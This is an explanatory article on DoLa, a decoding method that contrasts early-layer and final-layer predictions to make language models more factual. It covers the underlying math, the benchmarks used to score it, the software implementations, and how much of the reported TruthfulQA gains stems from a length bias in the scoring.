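# Contrasting early and late layers during decoding to make language models more factual

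## Background: predictions read from middle layers, and how factuality is scored

Layer-contrastive decoding chooses each word of a language model's output by comparing the model's prediction at its last layer with its prediction at an earlier layer. It raises the score of words whose probability increases between the two. The hope is that this favours true statements over ones that merely sound right, so that the model makes fewer factual errors without retraining or looking anything up. *DoLa*, short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers" (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), introduced the best-known method of this kind. Its opening example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, while the probability of the right answer, "Olympia", increases in the later layers. Subtracting the early prediction from the late one therefore raises the score of "Olympia"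 relative to "Seattle".

### From text to a next-token prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (GPT-2 has 50,257 of them). Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding method. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, and sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Plain decoding uses the model's final probabilities unchanged, and is the baseline for every method that follows.

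Inside the model, each token starts as a list of numbers, a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers: 32 in the smallest LLaMA model, 80 in the largest. The vector at a given position after layer ℓ is the hidden state $h_\ell$. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds its output to it:

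$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{feed-forward}_\ell$$

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the final layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix $W$, the output head, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

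### Reading a prediction out early

Since every layer adds to the same stream, the hidden states at all layers have the same length, and the output head accepts any of them. Applying it to an earlier layer gives a complete set of next-token probabilities for that depth, the early readout:

$$q_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell)$$

A writer under the name nostalgebraist introduced the technique in 2020 as the "logit lens", a tool for watching a prediction form across layers. Engineers had already used a similar step, early exit, to save computation by stopping partway through the network on easy tokens. Chuang and colleagues argue that the output head works on middle layers without extra training because the residual connections make hidden states change gradually. Reading from the middle layers also takes little extra computation. In *CHAIR*, Sun (2025) took 33 readouts per token from a 32-layer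 model, one after the embedding and one after each layer, all from the single pass that scores the text.

The early readout is still only an approximation. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that the logit lens shows what a layer has encoded only to the extent that the output matrix can decode it linearly. A layer may hold a fact in a form that later layers have yet to translate, and the early readout will miss it. In addition, Sun leaves out the rescaling step that the model applies before its final readout, so the early and final distributions come from slightly different operations.

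The larger worry is that readouts from the lower layers often carry almost no information. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Sun found readouts close to uniform up to about the middle of the network, where an answer's score depended mainly on how many tokens it had. *PruneCD* (2025) describes the same collapse, to a probability of about 10⁻⁵ for every token, which is what an even split over 100,000 tokens would give. It attributes the collapse to early exit skipping the top layers, which sharpen the probabilities that earlier layers have shaped. It proposes removing eight middle layers instead and running the rest. *PruneCD* has a rival method to promote, but Sun's measurements also show the collapse, so an early readout is not a reliable guide to what a smaller, weaker version of the model would predict.

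### Which errors a decoding rule can mend

A model can produce a false statement because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, lack the fact or store it too weakly to use. It can also do so when the weights hold the fact but another continuation ends up with a higher probability. Chuang, DoLa's first author, drew this distinction in a later doctoral thesis and presented DoLa as a remedy for the second problem. A decoding rule only re-ranks tokens using what the network has computed, so it cannot supply a missing fact. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge in the original paper that DoLa cannot correct misinformation a model acquired in training.

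*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the benchmark for which DoLa's results are best known, divides false answers by their cause in training. GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (it is 152,643) because it had not learned multiplication well enough from its data. Other false answers occur because the model has learned false claims that are common in its data. People often write that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, so a model trained on their writing gives that sentence a high probability. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods. In practice it is hard to tell which of the two causes produced a given false answer.

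A model that produces an imitative falsehood may or may not also have the correct answer stored in its weights. Lin and colleagues noted that interpretability research, as of 2021, could not systematically determine whether a model "knows" an answer it fails to give. A wrong answer on their benchmark therefore doesn't prove that a better decoding rule would have found the right one.

### Two forerunners

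The idea of subtracting a worse prediction from a better one began with two separate models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, paired a large model, the expert, with a small one from the same family, the amateur: OPT-13B with OPT-125M, for example, or 13 billion parameters against 125 million. They scored each candidate token $x$ by

$$\log p_{\text{expert}}(x) - \log p_{\text{amateur}}(x)$$

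Small models repeat themselves and wander off topic more than large ones do, so a token that the small model also rates highly is more likely to be repetitive or off topic. In the paper's main example, the large model puts much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", words already in the text. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1, but its lead over the small model's figure is much larger, so it ranks first after the subtraction.

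Used alone, the subtraction can give misleading scores to both very unlikely and very likely tokens. The large model gave the junk token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but their ratio gave the token the highest score of any. After the fragment "unic", both models give the ending "orn" a probability near 0.99, so the difference is almost zero and the only sensible token scores below bad ones.

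Li and colleagues solved both problems with one rule, the plausibility cut-off. It keeps only tokens whose probability in the large model is at least a fraction α of the top token's, and they set α to 0.1. This excludes "NetMessage". When "orn" has a probability of 0.99, no other token can reach the threshold of 0.099, so "orn" is chosen whatever its score. Removing the rule reduced their score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, from 0.92 to 0.01.

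With the cut-off in place, human raters preferred the method's text 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling for coherence, and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Nucleus sampling is a standard method that samples at random from only the likelier tokens. Li and colleagues expected their method to favor facts that only the large model had learned, but they did not test factuality. The method may not do so dependably, because large models also learn popular myths that small ones do not, and the subtraction can make both facts and myths more likely. Lin and colleagues had found that the largest models in a family were generally the least truthful on their questions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a truism, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

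The method also depends on the amateur making mistakes similar to the large model's. When Li and colleagues used a trigram model, which predicts from only the previous two tokens, MAUVE dropped to 0.73 because the trigram model's crude mistakes did not resemble the large model's. An amateur that gives every token the same probability leaves the large model's ranking unchanged. The early-layer readouts in Sun's measurements and in *PruneCD* are nearly uniform, so they come close to this case.

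Gera, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Bad Advice*, applied the contrast within a single model, a method they called autocontrastive decoding. Their main test used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, with layer 24 as the expert and layer 12 as the amateur (the contrast layer, in the terms used for DoLa below). They froze the model and trained a new linear head on web text for every even-numbered layer, rather than reusing the existing output head on the middle layers. They also trained a new head for the final layer so that the comparison would be fair. Tokens that failed the plausibility cut-off kept their original probabilities instead of dropping to zero.

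Repetition fell sharply with greedy decoding on Wikipedia passages. A diversity score that penalises repeated word sequences rose from 0.21 to 0.75, and topical coherence rose slightly, from 0.59 to 0.63. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use a whole passage to predict a word, rose from 0.43 to 0.55. GPT-2 XL, a model four times the size, scored 0.51. General prediction of Wikipedia text did not improve.

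Gera and colleagues did not measure factuality either, but they mention in their limitations section an anecdotal observation that the method can increase hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or made up. Chuang and colleagues, who report the opposite effect for DoLa, attribute the difference to model size. When they ran DoLa on GPT-2 Medium, accuracy on the news half of FACTOR, a four-option test explained below, fell from 41.0% to 22.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. They conjecture that a small model stores too few facts for its layers to differ usefully. The result is consistent with this, but one small model is weak evidence for a claim about size.

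### How TruthfulQA and FACTOR score a model

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, all written to elicit false answers that some people believe. Lin and colleagues tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. The best model in their 2021 study answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

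Each question comes with a set of true reference answers and a set of false ones, which also makes a multiple-choice test possible. In the original form of this test, the evaluator appends each answer to the question separately, so the model never sees the options together, and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Each log-probability is negative, so long answers tend to score lower whatever their content. Many people now show the model all the options and ask it to pick one. The post *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, by the benchmark's creators, criticises this practice because simple test-taking tricks can succeed at it. Chuang and colleagues used the original form.

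An invented question shows how the three scores differ. Suppose the question is "What does a spoon in the neck of an open champagne bottle do?" and a model gives the reference answers these probabilities:

| Reference answer | Label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It does nothing to the bubbles | true, marked as best | 0.040 |
| The champagne goes flat anyway | true | 0.015 |
| It has no effect on how long the champagne stays fizzy | true | 0.005 |
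| It keeps the champagne fizzy | false | 0.030 |
| It stops the gas from escaping | false | 0.010 |

MC1 checks whether the single answer marked as best scores higher than every false one. Here 0.040 exceeds 0.030, so the question scores 1. Sources disagree on the number of options. The authors' post pairs one correct answer with four or five incorrect ones, while *No One Size Fits All* (2026) counts four or five options in total. Guessing would thus earn between 17% and 25%, so an MC1 score in the twenties may be close to chance.

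MC2, a score described by Lin and colleagues, is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. In the example, that is 0.060 out of 0.100, or 0.60. *Quantized but Deceptive* (2025) instead counts the questions on which true answers get more total probability than false ones, so the example would score 1.

MC2 also has a weakness that MC1 lacks, because it depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Doubling every log-probability squares the probabilities and raises the example's MC2 from 0.60 to 0.65 without changing the ranking of the answers. Sun multiplies the scores of a trained classifier by 300 before computing MC2, and notes that the factor does not affect MC1 or MC3. A gain in MC2 alone therefore needs careful interpretation when a method replaces log-probabilities with another kind of score.

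MC3 is the fraction of true answers that score higher than every false one, averaged over questions. Sun and *TRACESTEER* (2026) both define it this way. In the example, only one of the three true answers scores above 0.030, so MC3 is one third. Da Silva and colleagues word it more loosely, as whether the set of correct answers gets a higher likelihood than the wrong ones, which could mean that every true answer must beat every false one. The example would then score 0. DoLa's published figures rule out that stricter reading. Any question that passed it would also pass MC1, so MC3 could never be higher than MC1, but Chuang and colleagues report an MC1 of 28.9 and an MC3 of 34.8 for LLaMA-13B with DoLa.

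FACTOR, which Muhlgay and colleagues released in 2023, tests longer text. Each item is a passage followed by four possible continuations, one of them true. Chuang and colleagues used two parts of FACTOR, one with passages from news and the other with passages from Wikipedia. The model gets an item right if it gives the true continuation the highest probability, and the score is accuracy, so guessing would get 25%. If a passage about the champagne custom had a true continuation at 0.020 and false ones at 0.025, 0.004 and 0.001, the item would score 0. The continuations are long sentences, and many of their tokens are words like "the" and "was" that carry no fact. Each of these tokens counts towards the continuation's probability just as a name or a date does. TruthfulQA answers are short, and a word or two usually determines whether they are true.

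## How DoLa computes the next token

A program that uses DoLa repeats the following calculation for every token, so the contrast layer can differ from one word to the next.

### From hidden states to a new distribution

The model processes the text so far as usual, and the program keeps the last position's hidden state $h_j$ after each layer $j$. Chuang and colleagues number the layers from 0, the word embedding (a token's vector before any layer has acted on it), to $N$, the final layer. The program computes the early readout, $q_j = \text{softmax}(W h_j)$, at several layers, along with the final distribution $q_N$, where $q_j(x)$ and $q_N(x)$ are the probabilities of token $x$. The early layers come from a candidate range $\mathcal{J}$, which the user picks once per task by trying the alternatives on held-out questions. LLaMA-7B has two such ranges, layers 0 to 15 and 16 to 31. LLaMA-13B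 has two, LLaMA-33B three and LLaMA-65B four, each 20 layers long. The program uses only the even-numbered layers in the range, which leaves eight or ten early readouts per token.

Next, the program measures how far each early readout is from the final distribution. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, $A_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(q_N + q_j)$:

$$\text{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x q_N(x)\log\frac{q_N(x)}{A_j(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x q_j(x)\log\frac{q_j(x)}{A_j(x)}$$

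The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. It reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.69, when no token has a positive probability in both. The contrast layer $M$ is the candidate with the largest value:

$$M = \arg\max_{j \in \mathcal{J}} \text{JSD}(q_N \,\|\, q_j)$$

Chuang and colleagues reason that when a layer's prediction differs greatly from the final one, later layers are more likely to have added facts that the earlier ones lacked. They want a contrast layer whose prediction is plausible but less factual, yet the rule for choosing it does not test for plausibility. A layer's prediction can also differ from the final one because it carries no information. Later experiments give some evidence of how well the rule chooses.

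The program then computes the contrast score of each token and applies the plausibility cut-off, with α set to 0.1 as in Li and colleagues' two-model method:

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} \log \dfrac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} & \text{if } q_N(x) \ge \alpha \max_w q_N(w) \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A last softmax turns the scores back into probabilities. Exponentiating undoes the logarithm, so each surviving token's new probability is its ratio divided by the sum of all the survivors' ratios:

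$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{q_N(x)/q_M(x)}{\sum_{y \in \text{survivors}} q_N(y)/q_M(y)}$$

The program either takes the most probable token from this distribution (greedy decoding) or samples from it. Chuang and colleagues used greedy decoding for short answers and reasoning problems, and sampling for chat replies.

The residual stream gives the contrast score a fairly simple meaning. The logarithm of a readout probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for every token. If $w_x$ is the row of $W$ that belongs to token $x$, then

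$$\log\frac{q_N(x)}{q_M(x)} = w_x \cdot (h_N - h_M) + \text{constant}$$

The difference $h_N - h_M$ is everything the layers after $M$ added to the stream, so DoLa ranks the surviving tokens only by what those layers added. This is only approximately true in a real model, which rescales the hidden state before its final readout.

### A worked example

The capital of Washington State can again serve as an example, with invented probabilities. The final layer gives "Seattle" 0.45, "Olympia" 0.35 and a meaningless token 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is spread across many other tokens, none above 0.04.

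Suppose the candidate range holds just two layers. The lower layer assigns probabilities of 0.50 to "Seattle", 0.05 to "Olympia" and 0.0001 to the stray token. The higher layer assigns them 0.48, 0.25 and 0.01. If all other tokens count as a single outcome, the divergence from the final layer is about 0.100 for the lower layer and 0.009 for the higher one, so DoLa uses the lower layer as the contrast layer.

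| Token | Final layer | Early readout | Ratio | Log of ratio | DoLa probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.35 | 0.05 | 7.0 | 1.95 | 0.89 |
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| stray token | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 200 | 5.30 | 0 (fails the cut-off) |

The cut-off is a tenth of the top probability, or 0.045, and only "Olympia" and "Seattle" reach it. "Olympia" gets a probability of 7.0 / 7.9, or about 0.89, and becomes the next word. Without the cut-off, the stray token would become the next word, with a probability of 200 / 207.9, or about 0.96, among these three.

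The choice of contrast layer determines how strongly DoLa changes the token probabilities. Contrasting with the higher layer would give ratios of 1.4 for "Olympia" and 0.94 for "Seattle", making "Olympia" the most likely token with a probability of only 0.60.

The same arithmetic can select a wrong answer. Suppose "Tacoma", another city in the state, had a probability of 0.05 at the final layer and 0.004 in the early readout. It would pass the cut-off, and its ratio of 12.5 would exceed that of "Olympia". DoLa would answer "Tacoma" with a probability of 0.61, although the final layer gave it only one-ninth the probability of "Seattle". The formula does not measure truth, so the method works only to the extent that the probabilities of true answers rise more between the early and final layers than those of false ones.

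### What the plausibility cut-off allows

Once a token passes the cut-off, its final probability affects its score only as the numerator of the ratio. The cut-off is therefore the main thing that keeps DoLa's choices close to the model's own predictions. When α is 1, only the most probable token passes and the method becomes greedy decoding, while at 0 every token passes and is ranked by its ratio alone.

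At α = 0.1, DoLa cannot change the choice of token when the top token's probability $p$ exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91. All the other tokens together have probability $1 - p$, which is then less than $0.1p$, so none of them can reach the $0.1p$ cutoff. Only the top token remains, and the program picks it whatever its contrast score.

This preserves easy predictions, such as the ending of a half-written word, but also confident errors. If a model gives "seven" a probability of 0.95 after "If you break a mirror, you will have", DoLa will also output "seven". The method can change a greedy choice only when the final layer's prediction is uncertain.

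When DoLa scores a ready-made answer, as in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, a single token that failed the cut-off would give the whole answer a score of −∞, so Chuang and colleagues replaced −∞ with −1,000 in these tests. Under plain scoring, a token with a probability of 0.01 lowers an answer's score by only 4.6 points, so under DoLa the number of tokens that fail the cut-off will usually outweigh everything else about an answer. The cut-off can therefore change how the answers rank even if the early readout contributes nothing.

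### Two limiting cases

Suppose first that the early readout is flat, so that it gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, $1/V$. Every ratio is then $V$ times the token's final probability. The factor $V$ cancels in the softmax:

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{q_N(x)}{\sum_{y \in \text{survivors}} q_N(y)}$$

When the early layer's readout is uniform, DoLa reduces to plain decoding restricted to the tokens that pass the cut-off. Greedy decoding then picks the same token as it would without DoLa, so the generated text doesn't change. Sampling changes slightly, because it can no longer draw the unlikely tokens that the cut-off removed. A model with near-uniform early readouts, such as the Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Sun measured, should therefore gain little from the contrast.

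The opposite case is more dangerous. Suppose the early readout and the final distribution agree exactly. Every ratio is 1 and every contrast score 0, so with $k$ survivors

$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{k}$$

When the two layers agree exactly, a token with a final probability of 0.05 becomes as likely as one with 0.50, because the subtraction removes all information about which of the remaining candidates was better. In practice the layers will agree only approximately, and small differences decide the result. Suppose the final layer gives "the" 0.50, "a" 0.20 and "its" 0.06, and the early layer gives the same probabilities except 0.055 for "its". The ratio of final to early probability is 1.09 for "its" and 1 for the others, so greedy decoding picks "its".

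Choosing the layer with the largest divergence offers some protection, since it avoids a candidate whose predictions match the final layer's if another candidate's differ. It can't help when all the candidates' predictions match. Chuang and colleagues observed that in LLaMA-7B, predictions of function words such as "was" and "the", and of words copied from the question, were largely settled by the middle layers. For such tokens, the predictions of every layer in the upper candidate range may be close to the final layer's. The cut-off makes this harmless if the model gives the word a probability above 91%, but a choice between "a" and "the" is often less certain than that.

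A low candidate range may therefore have little effect, while a high one may disturb words that were already fine. This is consistent with Chuang and colleagues' explanation of why lower layers worked better on FACTOR, whose long sentences contain many such words. The method is most likely to help between these extremes, where the early readout still favours the tempting wrong answer over the right one.

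### The repetition penalty

Chuang and colleagues expected that playing down the lower layers, which they associate with grammar, might produce ungrammatical text. They did not see this, but DoLa sometimes repeated earlier sentences, especially in long step-by-step reasoning. The cause is unclear, and the repetition is a little surprising because Gera and colleagues' similar contrast sharply reduced repetition in GPT-2.

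To reduce repetition, DoLa adds the repetition penalty that Keskar and colleagues introduced in 2019, with its strength θ set to 1.2. In its usual form, the penalty lowers the score of every token that has already occurred by dividing positive scores by θ and multiplying negative ones by θ. The version of DoLa in Hugging Face's Transformers software library applies the penalty after the contrast, so it acts on the contrast scores.

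These scores are usually small, so the penalty is mild. If "Olympia" had already occurred in the worked example, its score would fall from 1.95 to 1.62 and its probability from 0.89 to 0.85. In plain decoding, the penalty acts on raw logits, which can be much larger. A logit of 20 would fall to 16.7, which divides the token's odds relative to any other token by 28.

This difference may help explain why the penalty improved DoLa on two reasoning benchmarks but hurt plain decoding, as Chuang and colleagues report. A worked solution to an arithmetic problem has to repeat numbers from the question, so a strong penalty on repeated tokens makes the solution worse.

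The order of the steps also limits what the penalty can do. If the cut-off leaves only one token, lowering that token's score doesn't change which token is chosen, because all the others have a score of −∞. A loop therefore continues once the model assigns more than 91% probability to each next token in it.

Hugging Face's *Generation strategies*, an older guide to the library, recommends a repetition penalty of 1.2 with DoLa, but its example code does not set one. The code runs DoLa on SmolLM-1.7B, a small model, and asks for the world's highest peak. The output begins "Mount EverestMount Everest" and puts the summit at almost 9.5 kilometres (it is about 8.85). The guide gives no output without DoLa for the same question, so the example does not show that DoLa caused the repetition or the error.

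### Running cost

DoLa's extra computation comes from the early readouts and the divergences. Chuang and colleagues timed the method on Nvidia V100 processors, generating 50 tokens for each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. DoLa raised the time per token from 45.4 to 48.0 milliseconds on LLaMA-7B and from 321.6 to 324.9 milliseconds on LLaMA-65B. Across the four model sizes, it took between 1.01 and 1.08 times as long as plain decoding. On LLaMA-7B, the memory needed beyond the model itself rose from 2.5% to 3.6% of the model's size.

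The two-model method is much slower. By the same timings, running LLaMA-7B as the amateur and then LLaMA-13B as the expert would take about 123 milliseconds per token, compared with 83 for DoLa on LLaMA-13B.

Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) later measured a larger slowdown from DoLa in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, LLaMA-7B's average time per question rose from 0.84 to 1.03 seconds, which they report as 1.24 times the time for plain decoding. They attribute the increase to the readouts and divergence calculations for each candidate layer. The two studies' ratios are not directly comparable, because one study fixed the number of generated tokens and the other timed whole questions of varying length.

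The slowdown should also depend on vocabulary size. LLaMA-7B's output head multiplies a vector of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 32,000 rows, which takes about 131 million multiplications. Eight early readouts add about 1.05 billion to the model's usual 6.7 billion or so, an increase of 16%. Llama-3-8B has vectors of the same length but a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so eight readouts add about 4.2 billion multiplications, more than half of what the model usually performs for a token. Running time doesn't rise in proportion to the number of multiplications (the measured increase on LLaMA-7B was 6%), but the 2023 figures probably understate the slowdown on models with large vocabularies.

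### Software support

The code that Chuang and colleagues released works only with first-generation LLaMA models and includes a copy of an old version of Transformers (4.28.1). The user gives it a list of layer numbers. With one number, it uses plain decoding. With two, it uses a single contrast layer for the whole text, a variant called DoLa-static. With more than two, it selects the contrast layer by divergence.

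For a time, DoLa was also built into the Transformers library. According to the release notes, *pypi transformers 4.56.0*, the maintainers had moved it to a separate repository a few versions earlier and then deleted it from the library. The documentation for version 5.11.0, Hugging Face's *Generation* (June 2026), lists only greedy decoding, sampling, two forms of beam search and assisted decoding as supported methods. Users can still run DoLa by loading it from the repository "transformers-community/dola" with the `custom_generate` argument, which replaces the library's generation code with the downloaded version.

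That version has two preset candidate ranges, "low" and "high", and also accepts a list of layer numbers. The presets depend on the number of layers N:

| Layers in the model | "low" | "high" |
|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | every second layer from 0 up to the middle | every second layer from the middle up to the final layer |
| more than 40 | 0, 2, … 18 | N − 20, N − 18, … N − 2 |

In a 32-layer model, "low" covers layers 0 to 14 and "high" covers layers 16 to 30. In an 80-layer model, neither preset includes layers 20 to 59, so a user who wants those layers has to list them. Hugging Face recommends "high" for short answers, as in TruthfulQA, and "low" for longer reasoning. Those ranges worked best on LLaMA in 2023, but the advice may not hold for other models. When Sakai and colleagues chose DoLa's range for TruthfulQA by validation, the lower half performed better on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

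Some models use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into token scores. For these, the "low" preset starts at layer 2, because the readout at layer 0 would mostly return the token the model has just read instead of a useful prediction of the next one.

The code departs from the published formulas in ways that can affect results. Hugging Face applies the output head to the earlier hidden states without the rescaling that precedes the final readout. Hidden states in LLaMA-style models tend to be small in the early layers and grow with depth, so this omission probably flattens the readouts from the lowest layers and moves them towards the first limiting case.

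The divergence in the code is not quite the Jensen-Shannon divergence either. It measures from the average distribution to each layer instead of from each layer to the average:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x A_j(x)\log\frac{A_j(x)}{q_N(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x A_j(x)\log\frac{A_j(x)}{q_j(x)}$$

The two measures are nearly equal for similar distributions. But when one layer gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the other, the version in the code can grow without limit, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed 0.69. The choice of measure can therefore change which contrast layer DoLa selects.

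When the program generates several texts at once, it averages the divergences over all of them and uses one contrast layer for the whole batch, so the output for a given prompt can depend on the other prompts in the batch. The code fixes α at 0.1 with no setting to change it, does not support beam search, and prints a warning if the repetition penalty is below 1.2.

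## Multiple-choice tests: the first gains and how they were scored

The first evidence that DoLa makes models more factual came from multiple-choice tests on the original LLaMA models in 2023. Chuang and colleagues compared DoLa with plain decoding at four model sizes. The table gives their scores in per cent, with plain decoding first and DoLa second.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
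|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

To choose DoLa's range of candidate layers for TruthfulQA, Chuang and colleagues split the questions in two, picked the range with the best MC3 score on one half and tested it on the other. For FACTOR, the two halves were the news and Wikipedia passages. Every model ended up with its highest range of layers for TruthfulQA and its lowest for FACTOR.

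### Three scores that disagree

MC1, MC2 and MC3 are all calculated from the same list of answer scores, but DoLa affects them differently. MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points at every model size. MC1 rose by 6.6 points at 7B, or about 54 of the 817 questions. With DoLa, the model got about five more questions right at 13B, ten fewer at 33B, and two or three more at 65B. A score near 30% on 817 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so these last three changes are too small to distinguish from chance.

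Chuang and colleagues describe MC1 as a "winner takes all" metric that is more sensitive to fluctuations, and consider MC2 and MC3 more stable because they count all the answers. MC1's sensitivity could explain the small drop at 33B, but it does not explain why MC1 shows almost no gain in three of the four models while MC2 shows a very large one.

MC3 credits every true answer, not just the best one as MC1 does. With plain decoding, MC3 is six to eight points below MC1. With DoLa, the two are level at 7B, and MC3 is three to six points higher in the larger models. This suggests that above 7B, the gain went almost entirely to true answers other than the best one.

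The MC2 scores with DoLa are also strangely uniform. They all fall between 62.3 and 64.9, although the largest model has nine times as many parameters as the smallest. LLaMA-7B with DoLa beats LLaMA-65B with plain decoding by 17 points. The DoLa scores vary so little between models that they may depend more on the answer lists, or on how the scores are added up, than on what the models know.

The FACTOR gains are smaller. Six of the eight are between 1.4 and 3.7 points, and the gain on Wikipedia passages shrinks from 3.6 points at 7B to 0.2 at 65B. DoLa beat the two-model method, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur, in five of six FACTOR comparisons. The paper's text gives the exception as 13B on Wikipedia, but its table shows the exception at 33B. On TruthfulQA, the two-model method changed MC2 by no more than 2.3 points in either direction.

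### Adding up scores that are not probabilities

Chuang and colleagues left out DoLa's last step, the softmax, only for TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form, where they added up the raw contrast scores of each answer's tokens. They explained in an appendix that this gave better results, and published both sets of scores for LLaMA-7B. Using the softmax lowers MC1 from 32.2 to 31.9, MC2 from 63.8 to 52.2, and MC3 from 32.1 to 28.2.

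Half of the 23-point gain in MC2 at 7B therefore depends on leaving out the softmax. The paper does not make this comparison for the larger models, so it does not show how much of their MC2 gain would remain with the softmax. Leaving it out also favours DoLa because the choice was prompted by results on the same benchmark that the paper uses to report its gains.

The missing softmax would not affect greedy decoding, because at any one position the softmax lowers every candidate token's log-score by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged. But that amount varies from position to position, so it matters when adding up scores over whole answers of different lengths.

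To see how large the effect can be, suppose a question has one false answer of 4 tokens and one true answer of 10. Every token has a final probability of 0.3, so the two answers differ only in length. The last column gives the question's MC2.

| Scoring rule | False answer, 4 tokens | True answer, 10 tokens | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding: log of 0.3 per token | −4.8 | −12.0 | 0.0007 |
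| Raw contrast, each probability triples between the layers | 4.4 | 11.0 | 0.9986 |
| Raw contrast, each probability halves between the layers | −2.8 | −6.9 | 0.015 |
| Contrast with softmax, each token ends up at 0.6 | −2.0 | −5.1 | 0.045 |

Under plain decoding, an extra token can only lower an answer's total. But a raw contrast score is positive whenever a token's probability rises between the two layers, so adding that token raises the total. In the second row, the longer answer gets almost all of the weight only because it has six more tokens. Swapping the true and false labels would give an MC2 of 0.0014 under the same rule.

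Da Silva and colleagues identified this length bias in 2025. In their main text, they say that raw scores can favor or penalize long answers depending on the sign, as in the example. In their appendix, they describe all raw scores as positive. That cannot be true in general, because any token whose probability drops from the early layer to the late one gets a negative score, but most tokens should get positive scores when the early readout is vague.

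The size of the bonus follows from DoLa's own formula. Let $F_t$ be the contrast score of an answer's $t$-th token, and let $Z_t$ be the sum of the ratios $q_N(y)/q_M(y)$ over all tokens $y$ that pass the cut-off at that position. With the softmax, an answer of $n$ tokens scores

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(F_t - \log Z_t\right)$$

Leaving out the softmax removes the $\log Z_t$ terms, so the raw total is higher by their sum. Without a cut-off, $Z_t$ is at least 1, because both distributions add up to 1 and so at least one token must have a final probability at least as high as its early one. Each token's $\log Z_t$ is therefore zero or positive.

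If the early readout is flat, $Z_t$ equals the vocabulary size (32,000 for LLaMA), and the bonus is log 32,000, or about 10.4 per token. A token with a final probability of 0.01 scores −4.6 under plain decoding but +5.8 under raw contrast. Any token with a final probability above 1 in 32,000 raises the answer's score. The answer's total is then its plain decoding score plus a bonus that grows with its length.

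Da Silva and colleagues ran an experiment close to this limiting case, using no early layer. They shifted the final layer's logits so that the smallest was zero, added a constant to each, and summed the results over the answer's tokens without applying a softmax. A constant of 20 gave the largest improvement. The table compares the LLaMA-7B result with their own reruns of DoLa, which used the upper half of the layers and no cut-off.

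| Scoring of LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 25.7 | 40.6 | 19.2 |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8 | 52.0 | 28.0 |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6 | 61.8 | 30.1 |
| Final-layer logits plus 20, no early layer | 31.8 | 61.5 | 30.0 |

The last two rows are almost identical, so rewarding length is enough to produce DoLa's best-known score. The constant raised MC2 in all ten models tested. A result in the original paper is also consistent with this: LLaMA-7B still reached an MC2 of 61.7 when contrasted only with its word embedding, which contains no information about the text before the last token.

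Length bias explains only part of the gain at 7B. With the softmax in place, DoLa still gained about six points on MC1 and nine on MC3, in both the original paper and the rerun. Da Silva and colleagues call the remaining gain on LLaMA-7B substantial in their main text, and their table supports this, although they write in their appendix that the raw scores create an "illusion" of improvement. On most of the other models they tried, DoLa with the softmax produced little or no gain.

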